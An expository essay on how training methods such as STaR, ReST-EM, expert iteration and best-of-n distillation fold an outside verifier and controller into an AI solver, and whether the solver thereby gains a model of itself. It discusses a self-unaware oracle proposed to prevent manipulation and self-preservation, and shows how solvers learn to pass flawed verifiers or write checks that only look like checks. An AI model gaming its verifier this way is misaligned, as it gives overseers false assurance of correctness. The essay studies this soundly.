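# How training moves external checking and stopping into an AI solver

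## A solver whose checking and stopping are done by other modules

Many AI systems that solve problems combine a language model that writes answers with software that runs the model, tests each answer, and either passes it on or has the model write another. This division is useful because an engineer can inspect or replace a testing program far more easily than a skill a neural network has learned. It also interests some safety researchers, because a model that never has to judge its own work or manage its own time might not need any information about itself. Several behaviours they worry about, such as manipulating people or resisting shutdown, seem to require that information.

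Training complicates this, because developers often train the model on the results of the same tests, and the model may then learn to do part of the testing itself. How much of the outside software's work it learns to do depends on the training method. Whether any of what it learns counts as information about the model itself is a separate question.

### One problem, from start to finish

The *solver* is the model that proposes answers. The *verifier* is a module outside the solver that judges whether an answer is acceptable. The *controller* is another module outside the solver that determines how long the solver works, when it stops and whether it tries again.

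Suppose a solver for competition mathematics gets the right answer 30% of the time. The controller passes it a problem with a limit of 4,000 tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models read and write). The solver writes out some reasoning and an answer. If it runs past the limit, the controller cuts it off and counts the attempt as a failure. Otherwise the verifier checks the answer. If the verifier accepts it, the controller releases it. If the verifier rejects it, the controller starts the solver again from scratch, stopping after four attempts in all.

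Suppose the verifier never errs and the solver has a 30% chance of being right on each attempt at any problem. With up to four attempts, the system solves 76% of problems (1 − 0.7⁴), although the solver itself has not improved. A more realistic verifier might accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 41% chance of acceptance (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), and only 66% of accepted answers are right. Over four attempts, the system gives a right answer 58% of the time, a wrong answer 30% of the time, and no answer 12% of the time.

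The benefit of repeated attempts depends on the assumption of equal chances. If the solver gets three problems in ten right every time and never solves the other seven, four attempts with a perfect verifier still leave the system at 30%, and the controller wastes a lot of computing on problems the solver can't do. To avoid that waste, the controller would need some indication of which problems this particular solver can do. In the arrangement described so far, that information about the solver is held outside it.

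Real systems can split the checking between the solver and other modules. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built a controller around Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing the model. Before solving a problem, the model gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether it can solve it. After each attempt, it gives another for whether its answer is right. A small classifier, which the researchers fitted on 100 separate problems, uses the two scores to decide whether to stop or retry. If there are several attempts, a further step picks one of them. On 1,859 problems in science, coding and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem, and the cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts every time and having an aggregator produce the final answer cost $1.42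 per question and reached 53.7%, so extra sampling alone does not explain the gain.

Here a module outside the solver decides when to stop, using information from inside the solver. Across nine language models, Cao and colleagues also found that such scores predicted correctness, but the length of the models' reasoning did not consistently follow the scores. The models had usable information about their chances of being correct but mostly did not use it to decide how long to reason.

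### Monitoring and control

Psychologists have terms for this kind of division within one person's mind. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, studied how people judge and manage their own memory. They split the mind's work into an *object-level*, which does the remembering, and a *meta-level*, which supervises it. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. *Control* is the flow from the meta-level to the object-level, and it makes the object-level start, continue or end an action.

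On their account, the meta-level contains a model of the object-level, but the object-level has no model of the meta-level. They cite Conant and Ashby, who showed in 1970 that steering a process towards a goal requires a model of that process. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which restates the theory for language models, keeps this asymmetry. The asymmetry makes the scheme attractive for a solver because the part that solves the problem can work without information about how it is supervised.

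In their account of a memory search, someone tries to recall the capital of Finland and nothing comes to mind. The person keeps searching if the feeling of knowing the answer is still strong enough and more time seems worth spending; otherwise, the person stops. The stronger the feeling, the longer people took to give up. Monitoring can control when people stop even if it is inaccurate. In one experiment, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and they then recalled 49%.

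In the mathematics example, the verdict is monitoring and the retry is control. The token limit is different because it cuts off promising and hopeless attempts at the same point. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark of self-monitoring in language models, treats this as a distinct pattern, control without monitoring, in which the system applies a blanket policy whether or not its output is correct. (Cao and colleagues found something close to the reverse in their nine models.) The pattern will matter later because a solver can also learn a blanket policy through training, and from outside it may look much like judgement.

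### Why anyone would want a solver with no model of itself

Part of the case for using separate modules is practical. *Before you &lt;think&gt;, monitor* (2025) cites experiments from 2024 in which models did worse when they criticised their own answers, partly because they rejected correct answers and invented faults. Only sound outside verifiers improved the results. The paper suggests splitting the work between a small monitoring model, a mid-sized generator, and a larger model or symbolic program as verifier. Developers have since trained models specifically to check their work, so the 2024 results are weak evidence about current models, but an independent check is appealing even without those results.

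Steven Byrnes (2019) proposed a more ambitious system, intended to be safe, in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. It would answer questions using a model of the world, built by learning to predict masked pieces of data from the internet. The model would contain no specially marked entry for the system itself, its parts or its effects. Byrnes imagined the system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. News stories might lead it to represent an AI project on that machine, but it could not conclude that the project was itself. A user would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, then try the cure.

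Byrnes's safety argument is that a system can steer the world on purpose only if it has a record of its own operations ("I wrote 0 into this register") and knows their effects (a programmer reads the register and acts on it). Hiding the effects is very hard, since any useful system sees data that its own answers have affected. Byrnes therefore proposed removing the record, and expected this to prevent manipulation, deception and self-preservation.

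A commenter under the post agreed that such an oracle, if someone could build it, would be reasonably likely to fix the problems that come from agency, but objected that "we have no idea how to do this". Knowing that it affects the world often helps a system predict the world, so training for good prediction may produce the self-awareness that the designer meant to leave out. The commenter also did not see how anyone could tell in advance whether a given system would be self-unaware. Byrnes had given three example designs, and the commenter thought at least two of them could well lead to self-aware systems. Byrnes conceded that the third, an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, was "not obvious" either. Another commenter disputed the safety claim, using evolution as a counterexample because it has no self-awareness but produces things that preserve themselves and gather resources.

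The objection about construction seems to me-free readers of the exchange the harder one to answer, and Byrnes moved a fair way towards it.

Nobody had a method for building such a system or a test for recognising one. Within weeks, Byrnes's next post on the subject, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), granted that cutting off reflective information might worsen the world-model, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. The post relied on other constraints, including locking the world-model after training. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes called the term "self-awareness" the "first and biggest mistake" of the original proposal. The important question was whether an algorithm performs an operation because of its likely effects outside the computation. A robot that learns by trial and error does this almost from the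 start, without any concept of "me". It makes a random movement, receives a reward, and repeats the movement.

By 2021 Byrnes also thought that general AI would probably need reinforcement learning, which the 2019 proposal had described as completely incompatible with a self-unaware design. Developers now routinely train solvers with reinforcement learning. The arrangement of solver, verifier and controller also resembles the oracle only loosely. It removes one need for the solver to have a model of itself, but does not prevent one from forming.

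### How training changes a solver

A language model uses the text so far and its *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it, to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Sampling* means drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Because the draws are random, a solver that gets a problem wrong on one attempt can get it right on the next, so retrying can help.

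*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on chosen examples. For each example, a procedure called gradient descent shifts the model's weights slightly to make the example's tokens more probable. The examples may come from people, another model, or the solver's own accepted answers.

*Reinforcement learning* needs no example answers. The solver samples its own attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the update makes the tokens of high-reward attempts more probable and those of low-reward attempts less probable. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, so it does not distinguish between the steps that led there. If a successful attempt includes a line that double-checks some arithmetic, the update makes that line more probable whether or not it helped.

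A *frozen solver* is one whose weights no longer change, so any difference between two of its runs must come from the input, the settings or the random draws. Cao and colleagues used a frozen solver throughout.

### What a solver might absorb

A solver *absorbs* an outside module's work when it learns, through training, to do internally what the module used to do. In the mathematics example, suppose that after some rounds of training the solver is right 45% of the time with the verifier and controller switched off. Very different changes could produce that result.

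The solver may have only a *learned preference*, meaning that it is more likely to produce what the verifier accepts. It picks a sound factorisation more often and a tempting false step less often. This reproduces the verifier's effect on which answers come out, but the solver writes no extra lines and tests nothing. If the verifier was systematically wrong in some way, the preference will include the same error.

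Or the solver may have learned *self-checking*, meaning steps in which it tests and may revise its own answer. For example, it might get x = 3, substitute 3 into the equation, find that the two sides differ, and return to an earlier step. This is much closer to having an internal verifier, and it uses tokens.

A *success estimate* is a quantity inside the solver that predicts whether its current attempt will turn out correct. The solver could use it in place of the controller to decide when to stop, but only if the estimate differs between attempts that will succeed and attempts that will fail. An estimate of 0.45 on every attempt is perfectly calibrated for this solver but useless for choosing which attempts to continue. The scores that Cao and colleagues collected had a milder form of this weakness. They differed enough between problems to guide retries, but they often barely differed between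 attempts at the same problem and did not reliably identify the best answer, so the researchers hid them from the step that chose the final answer.

Here, a *self-model* is information in the solver about its own abilities, limits or situation that affects what it does. A learned preference is not enough on its own, because it can consist entirely of information about which mathematical steps tend to lead to right answers, whoever takes them. Self-checking need not involve a self-model either. Putting 3 back into an equation tests the number 3, and the same lines would test an answer from a textbook. A solver that checks every answer once is following a blanket policy, but one that checks more carefully on the kinds of problem where it tends to make mistakes has a small self-model, because information about its own weaknesses is guiding its behaviour.

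A success estimate is the most likely of these to qualify, but it must meet two conditions. First, it must affect what the solver does. An estimate that researchers can read from the network but that doesn't change the output doesn't meet the definition. Second, it must be about the solver, because an estimate that tracks only how hard a problem looks, and predicts any other model's failures equally well, is mostly information about problems.

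### Two routes in

Nelson and Narens wrote that control can change the state of the object-level process or the process itself. This distinction matches the two ways outside modules can affect a solver.

*Weight updates* change how the solver produces answers. The verifier's verdicts determine which answers the solver trains on, or how much reward each attempt earns, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. The solver may never read a verdict, but its changed probabilities persist on every later problem, including those no verifier checks. The simplest case is training the solver on its own accepted answers.

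*Returned signals* change the state. A returned signal is a budget, verdict or score from an outside module that is placed in the solver's input, such as "your last answer was rejected" or "1,200 tokens remain". A frozen solver can respond to these signals, but the effect ends once the text leaves its input. In the system that Cao and colleagues built, each retry begins with the solver's earlier answers, its confidence in each and its stated reasons for that confidence. They left out the earlier reasoning so that the new attempt would not be tied to it.

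Essays disagree about whether such feedback leads to a self-model. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, which describes itself as speculative, predicts that models will become more self-aware as the loop between their outputs and inputs gets faster and carries more information. *Predictions & Self-awareness* disagrees in the case of systems that only predict. It argues that an animal recognises itself in a mirror by matching the image to an inborn sense of self, and that a predictor without this sense has nothing to match. A solver that reads "your last answer was rejected" needs to do less recognising than the animal, because the message already identifies the answer as the solver's.

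The routes can also combine. If developers train a solver with budgets and verdicts in its input, it can learn through weight updates to use them, and it may keep some of what it learned after those signals are removed.

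## Self-taught reasoning and expert iteration

In several well-known training methods, the solver attempts a batch of problems, developers fine-tune it on the answers the verifier accepts, and the process repeats. The training data contains neither the rejected attempts nor any explanation of why the accepted ones passed.

### How STaR works

In *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such a loop to teach a language model to reason in writing before it answers. They started with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and sets of questions that came with right answers but no reasoning. They put a handful of worked examples in front of each question to show the model the format. Each example included a short written argument, or *rationale*, leading to the answer.

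In each round, the model wrote a rationale and an answer for every question. The researchers checked the answers against the key and kept the rationales that led to correct ones. For each question the model got wrong, they marked the right answer in the prompt and asked for a rationale that led to it, a step they called *rationalization*. If the new rationale reached the right answer, they kept it and deleted the hint, so the training data looked as if the model had found the answer unaided. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original GPT-J on everything they had kept. That copy wrote the rationales for the next round, and they repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising.

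Rationalization is included because, without it, questions the model always fails would add nothing to training, and the model would stop improving once it stopped solving new questions.

STaR's scores are now of historical interest. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1%, and rationalization added only 0.6 points. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without any working.

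The answer key is the verifier here, and it tests only the final answer. On a five-choice question, a guess is right a fifth of the time, whatever the rationale. Zelikman and colleagues collected rationales that reached the right answer by bad arguments. One question asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran up to its home. The rationale was that squirrels are not small dogs, and the answer was "tree". In another, a man buys coffee while he waits for his wife to arrive from France. The reasoning supported an airport, but the answer given was "train station", which matched the key.

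Even so, the filter seems to have improved the reasoning somewhat. Zelikman and colleagues showed crowdworkers GPT-J's rationales for questions it had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale higher. The test was small (50 questions and 20 people), but the result is plausible, since sound arguments reach right answers more often than unsound ones. The benefit depends on that correlation. When the researchers made sampling more random to collect more candidates, right answers with wrong reasoning became much more common and the trained models got worse. In the addition task, the written working became nonsensical.

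### What an exact fit to accepted answers gives

Later variants simplified the method. *AdaSTaR* (2025) describes several that draw many answers per problem and drop rationalization. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, did this with Google's PaLM 2 models and called the method ReST-EM. They drew 32 solutions for each competition mathematics problem in the MATH dataset and 64 for each programming task in APPS. They kept the solutions that matched the answer key or passed the test cases, up to ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate, and fine-tuned the original model on them. They left out rationalization because in early trials it produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. Their sampling was as random as some of the settings that had harmed GPT-J, but it apparently did not cause the same damage, perhaps because PaLM 2 was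 a much stronger model.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that Singh and colleagues used to derive the method. The part of the derivation that matters here is short. Take a single problem. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the solver writes the output *y*, meaning the reasoning and the answer together, and let *a*(*y*) be the probability that the verifier accepts *y*. The chance that the solver writes *y* and the verifier accepts it is *p*(*y*) × *a*(*y*). Adding this up over all possible outputs gives *Z*, the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. Among the accepted outputs, *y* therefore has the share *p*(*y*) × *a*(*y*) ÷ *Z*. Fine-tuning makes the training examples as probable as it can, and the best possible fit reproduces their shares exactly:

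*p*new(*y*) = *p*old(*y*) × *a*(*y*) ÷ *Z*

In words, the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times its acceptance rate.

The same expression describes a frozen solver that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt. The chance that the first attempt is *y* and is accepted is *p*(*y*) × *a*(*y*). The chance of one rejection followed by an accepted *y* is (1 − *Z*) times that, and summing over every possible number of rejections gives *p*(*y*) × *a*(*y*) ÷ *Z*. One round of perfectly fitted filtering therefore produces a solver whose single attempt has the same distribution as the final output of the old solver, the verifier and a controller that allows unlimited attempts. If the verifier accepts 37% of attempts, the old system needs 2.7 attempts on average. The new solver needs one, and it has absorbed the verifier and controller in the sense that it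 can run with both switched off.

In the earlier mathematics example, the controller gave up after four failures. A solver trained on accepted answers does not learn to give up, because a verifier that looks for the right answer never accepts "I can't solve this". That output has an acceptance rate of zero, so an exact fit gives it a probability of zero. If the solver never solves a problem, there are no accepted answers to fit, and the formula does not determine what the solver will write.

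Real training falls well short of an exact fit. With a verifier that never errs, the formula predicts 100% accuracy on every problem the solver has any chance of solving, but Singh and colleagues found gains on new MATH problems of 5.9 percentage points for the smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the larger. One reason is the limited number of samples. A solver that gets a problem right 1% of the time has a 72% chance of producing no right answer in 32 attempts (0.99³²), which leaves the training set with no solution to that problem. A larger reason is that the formula covers only the training problems, and what the solver learns from them has to carry over to others. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily from round to round, but most of the gain on new MATH problems came in the first round, and accuracy on new APPS problems fell in the second. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting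 to a small training set.

The choice of starting weights also matters only because the fit is imperfect. *AdaSTaR* distinguishes methods that restart from the original model in every round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, from those that keep training the latest one. If the fit were exact, both would produce the same solver, because the accepted outputs alone would determine the result. Singh and colleagues found that the two did about equally well on APPS, but restarting from the original model gave substantially better results on a different programming test.

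### Errors the solver inherits

The formula uses only the acceptance rate, not whether an answer is right, so what happens to a verifier's mistakes depends on how they are distributed.

Suppose the solver is right on 30% of its attempts at a problem, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 30 right answers and 7 wrong ones. If the solver is then trained to match the accepted answers exactly, it is right 30 times in 37, or 81% of the time. The result of a second round depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepted.

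If the verifier's errors are random, each wrong answer has a one-in-ten chance of being accepted every time it is judged. The second round then removes nine-tenths of the remaining wrong answers, and accuracy reaches 98% (0.30 ÷ 0.307). After a third round it is above 99%. A verifier that makes random errors is therefore good enough, given enough rounds.

Suppose instead that the verifier makes the same error every time. The problem is an equation, and one common mistake is to keep an extra root that does not satisfy the original equation. Seven in every 100 attempts contain this mistake, and the verifier always accepts them because it does not test for extra roots. It rejects all other wrong answers. The first round again brings accuracy to 81%. But the verifier now accepts every answer the solver gives, so further rounds remove nothing and accuracy stays at 81%.

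| | Random errors: accuracy | Random errors: accepted | Same errors every time: accuracy | Same errors every time: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 37% | 30% | 37% |
| After one round | 81% | 83% | 81% | 100% |
| After two rounds | 98% | 98% | 81% | 100% |

A developer who watches only the acceptance rate would prefer the solver in the right-hand columns, which passes every time but gets almost a fifth of its answers wrong. Training raised the share of attempts with the extra root from 7% to 19%, because it moved part of the probability of the rejected answers to this mistake.

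Most practical verifiers resemble this second kind more than the first. Checking the same answer against an answer key or a fixed set of test cases always gives the same result, so a program that fails only on untested inputs will pass in every round. The unsound rationales in STaR are another example, since the answer key accepts any rationale that reaches the correct answer.

This weakens one practical advantage of a separate verifier, which is that engineers can replace it. If they add a test for extra roots to a system with a frozen solver, the system stops releasing answers with extra roots the same day. A solver trained on the old verifier's verdicts keeps producing those answers in 19% of its attempts until developers retrain it. The new verifier can still reject them, but only where developers keep it running.

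### How much of a search a network can absorb

In STaR, the outside module is an answer key that doesn't change during training. *Expert iteration*, an older method that Zelikman and colleagues drew on, improves the outside module along with the solver. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges.

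The solver is a neural network, the "apprentice", which assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. The outside module, the "expert", is a tree search. It plays out thousands of continuations from the current position, favoring moves that have gone well so far, and then picks the move it has explored most. In each round, the apprentice plays games to supply positions, the expert searches them, and the researchers train a new apprentice to match the expert's choices. They then build a new expert that uses the new apprentice's probabilities to direct its search. The search acts as both verifier and controller because it tests candidate moves and allocates effort among them.

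In a preliminary experiment, Anthony and colleagues measured how well a network could imitate a plain search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move. After training on several hundred thousand positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead, so by this measure it had absorbed the whole external search. When the researchers then used the network's probabilities to guide the search, the guided version beat the plain one in 97% of games. Consulting the network made the search about twice as slow, but the extra time alone would have helped much less, since a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

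AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently for Go, shows how large the difference between playing with and without search can remain after a long training run. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network to match the search's move probabilities and predict the winner of each game. Training began from random weights and ran for 40 days and 29 million games. They then tested the network with search, at five seconds per move, and alone, playing the move it rated most probable.

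"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" reports the results as Elo ratings, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's network alone was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier program that beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. The network had therefore absorbed enough in training to play almost as well without search as AlphaGo Fan did with it. With search, the same network was rated 5,185. Taken literally, the 2,130-point difference means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, a rate too low to measure in a match. Elo has no natural zero, so the share of the full program's strength that the network had absorbed can't be given as a percentage, but most of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over AlphaGo Fan still came from search.

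There are good reasons for the difference to persist. The network has to compress what the search found in millions of positions into one set of weights, and it evaluates each move's position in a single pass, while the search can focus its computation on the position on the board. Because the search uses the network, it also gets stronger as the network learns.

A language model can write out intermediate steps, so it could in principle carry out a search in its own text if its training examples contained one. The Go network was limited to one pass and could not do this. It learned from the search which moves to prefer.

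### Training a verifier on the rejected answers

The methods above filter out wrong answers, which outnumber right ones by more than two to one when a solver is right 30% of the time. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used these wrong answers to train a second model.

The researchers used LLaMA 2 and Code LLaMA, language models from Meta with 7 and 13 billion weights, on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. In each of three rounds, they drew 16 solutions per problem and used the answer key or test cases to label each one right or wrong. They trained the solver on the right solutions, much as in ReST-EM, and the verifier on both right and wrong ones. To train the verifier, they paired each right solution with a wrong solution to the same problem and adjusted the verifier to make the right one more probable relative to the wrong one, using the model's state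 before this training as the reference policy. At test time, the solver wrote many candidates and the verifier picked one.

Combining self-training with a verifier beat using either one alone, by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. On MBPP, successive versions of the verifier contributed more of the improvement than those of the solver. Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier during training, to choose which correct solutions the solver should train on. They saw no substantial gain over using it only after training, though they tried only one task and one way of sampling. After three rounds of this on MBPP, the solver alone got 46.3% of problems right, and using the verifier to choose from 64 candidates still added about seven points, for a score of 53.2%.

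The verifier in V-STaR scores a solution by the probability that it would have written that solution itself, without writing out any checks. The score reflects a preference learned from pairs of right and wrong solutions. After a small number of training updates, the verifier had become much better at picking solutions from a list but had begun to get worse at producing them. This may be because training on pairs rewards only the difference in probability between the right solution and the wrong one, which can grow even as both become less likely. Using separate weights for the solver and the verifier avoids this problem and also keeps the checker outside the solver.

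### Whether filtering teaches checking

A solver trained only on accepted answers might still learn to check its work if some of those answers contain checks. The reweighting formula gives an estimate of how much more often it would check. Suppose 10% of the solver's attempts at a problem include a line that tests the answer, and these attempts are right 48% of the time, while the others are right 28% of the time. A perfect verifier then accepts 30 attempts in 100, and 4.8 of those 30 contain a check. If the solver is trained to fit the accepted attempts exactly, the share of its attempts with a check rises from 10% to 16%. The solver now gets this problem right every time, but 84% of its attempts contain no check. Further rounds change nothing, because the verifier already accepts every attempt.

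Filtering by itself guarantees only a learned preference. It increases checking only to the extent that the solver already writes checks and that solutions with checks are accepted more often. If the solver never writes a check, fitting the filtered solutions exactly will not introduce one. On new problems the formula no longer applies, and a habit of checking might carry over better than a preference for particular steps, so filtered training could still strengthen self-checking in a solver that already did some. STaR shows little sign of this. On GSM8K, the trained GPT-J used the same number of calculation steps as the human solution a little over half the time, and when the numbers differed it typically used fewer. This is weak evidence, because GPT-J was a small model and a check need not involve a calculation.

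The checks that survive the filter are also a biased sample. A perfect verifier accepts only attempts that end in a right answer, so whenever an accepted attempt closes with "this checks out", the statement is true. Attempts that closed with the same words after a wrong answer have been discarded. The solver can fit the remaining data by actually substituting its answer into the equation or by learning that solutions tend to end with a reassuring sentence, and nothing in the accepted attempts favours actual checking.

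## Distilling best-of-n selection and search into one attempt

A filter treats all accepted answers alike, but many verifiers score each answer, so the controller can compare them. In *best-of-n*, the solver writes *n* answers to a problem, the verifier scores them, and the controller releases the highest-scoring one. The method is simple and works well, but each released answer takes *n* times as much computation to produce. Developers therefore often *distil* the selection, which means training the solver to write, in one attempt, the kind of answer that best-of-n would pick. Meta did this in 2023 when it fine-tuned its Llama 2 models on best-of-n winners.

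### How selection changes the odds

Let *p*(*y*) again be the probability that the solver writes the output *y*, and let *F*(*y*) be the share of the solver's outputs on the same problem that score lower than *y*. For *y* to win, one of the *n* draws must be *y*, and the other *n* − 1 must all score lower. If outputs never tie and the solver rarely writes the same one twice, the probability that best-of-n releases *y* is

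*p*best(*y*) = *n* × *p*(*y*) × *F*(*y*)ⁿ⁻¹

With *n* = 8, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes 8 times as likely, while a median answer (*F* = 0.5) becomes one sixteenth as likely (8 × 0.5⁷ = 1/16). Only answers in about the top quarter become more likely.

A verifier that marks answers only as right or wrong produces many ties, so best-of-8 makes right answers less than eight times as likely. For the solver that gets 30% of its attempts right, best-of-8 with a perfect verifier reaches 94% (1 − 0.7⁸), which is about three times as likely. This again assumes that the solver has the same 30% chance on every problem. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that more samples raise final accuracy only when the candidates are diverse enough and the selector is reliable.

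An unreliable selector can do damage because best-of-n releases the highest-scoring attempt. Suppose 1% of the solver's attempts contain a mistake that earns the top score. Best-of-8 releases such an attempt 8% of the time, and best-of-64 releases one 47% of the time. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses *n* from data. One of its rules picks the *n* with the best guaranteed improvement over a single attempt, after allowing for uncertainty in the estimate.

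Researchers usually measure how far selection moves a solver with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. To compute it, they take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each released answer has become, and average over the released answers. For best-of-n, that logarithm is log *n* + (*n* − 1) × log *F*(*y*). The average of log *F* for the best of *n* draws is −1/*n*, so the divergence is

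log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This comes to 1.20 for *n* = 8 and 3.17 for *n* = 64. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had presented it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-*n* can at most double the better output's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as *n* increases. For the 30% solver with a right-or-wrong verifier, the true divergence at *n* = 8 is 0.93. The expression is accurate when ties are rare and every output is improbable, as is typical of long texts with finely graded scores.

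A small divergence matters because it suggests that the solver has kept most of its other abilities. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that, at each level of divergence, best-of-n's answers beat an ordinary answer from the original solver almost as often as the best possible method's answers do. The best-of-n distribution is therefore a sensible target for training.

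### BOND

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained solvers to match the best-of-n distribution directly, using a method called *BOND*. The verifier was a reward model, a network that scores replies. They had to decide how to measure the mismatch between the solver and its target, and the KL divergence gives different results depending on its direction.

The forward direction penalizes a solver for rarely writing what best-of-n would release. Reducing it amounts to fine-tuning on best-of-n winners, which can spread the solver's probability too widely. The backward direction penalizes a solver for writing what best-of-n would seldom release. Reducing it amounts to reinforcement learning with log *F*(*y*) as the reward, which can make the solver's outputs too uniform. Sessa and colleagues used a weighted average of the two, the *Jeffreys divergence*. In a news summarization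 task with *n* = 8, weighting the two equally reduced both divergences. The solver's outputs ranked as high as those from training with the backward direction alone, and well above those from training with the forward direction alone.

The reward requires *F*(*y*), which the researchers estimated in these experiments by drawing 16 answers from the reference policy (the solver before training) and counting how many scored no higher than *y*.

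A fixed *n* also limits how much the solver can improve, since a perfect imitation of best-of-4 is only as good as best-of-4. In the summarization task, rewards leveled off, and did so sooner for smaller *n*. Repeating the process can raise this limit. If a solver already matches best-of-2, picking the better of two of its answers gives best-of-4 of the original solver, and ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would give best-of-1,024. Sessa and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed reference policy with a moving *anchor*, a copy of the solver that trails behind it. In their comparison with other methods, each training step moved the anchor's weights 2% of the way towards the solver's.

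The practical version, J-BOND, needs three attempts per prompt, two from the anchor and one from the solver. Training makes the better of the two anchor answers more probable. It penalizes the solver's own attempt only if that attempt scores below both anchor answers. The penalty is log 16 so that the average matches the ideal reward for a median answer, which is log 0.5 = −log 2. A median answer scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 16 ÷ 4 = log 2.

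On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, J-BOND achieved higher reward for a given divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method did at any of four settings. Google used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models. These models were conversational, and the main measure of success was the reward model's own score, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well J-BOND would distill selection by a verifier of mathematical answers.

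Later work has often used a simpler method, in which developers draw several candidates, pair a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one, and train the solver to favor the first. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) applies this to a live voice system. Best-of-n takes too much compute there, and it can't be used during live speech because the verifier needs complete candidates before the system can say its first word. The method finds the lowest-scoring turns in real dialogues, generates alternatives for each, and pairs the best alternative with the worst.

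Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger *n* makes each such pair more informative, but that the winners then cluster at the top of the ranking and the data contains few comparisons between middling answers. They recommend a large *n* when preference labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck.

None of these methods has the solver compare candidates in its own text. The solver trains on winners, or on winners and losers separately, and learns a preference from comparisons made elsewhere. Selection can still increase self-checking, and more strongly than a filter does, if the verifier scores it higher. If 10% of attempts contain a check and a reward model ranks all of those above the rest, 57% of best-of-8 winners contain one (1 − 0.9⁸). But a reward model that scores the whole text might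 also reward a line that only looks like a check.

### Recovering the verifier's scores from the solver

The best-of-n formula also lets anyone who has the trained solver and the reference policy rank answers as the verifier would, without running the verifier. The trained solver's probability for an answer, divided by the reference policy's, is *n* × *F*(*y*)ⁿ⁻¹, which rises with *F*(*y*). If *n* = 8 and training has made an answer 16 times rarer, its verifier score was at the median. The scores themselves can't be recovered, because best-of-n uses only their order.

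Reinforcement learning allows a reader to recover the scores too. In *KL-regularized* reinforcement learning, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy, where β sets how costly it is to move away. The best possible solution multiplies each output's old probability by e^(*r*(*y*)/β) and divides by a constant *Z*, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges this into

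*r*(*y*) = β × log(*p*new(*y*) ÷ *p*old(*y*)) + β × log *Z*

*Z* is the same for every answer to a given problem, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Suppose β = 0.5, and training has made one answer four times as likely and another half as likely. The ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's has grown eightfold, so the first answer's reward was higher by 0.5 × log 8, or about 1.04. The paper uses the identity to train a model on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Hosseini and colleagues trained their verifier this way. Sessa and colleagues and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) both point out that best-of-n is a special case of the same solution, with log *F*(*y*) as the reward and β = 1/(*n* − 1).

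The identity can also assign credit within an answer. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. Researchers call these terms an *implicit process reward* because they give each step a score even though the verifier judged only the complete answer.

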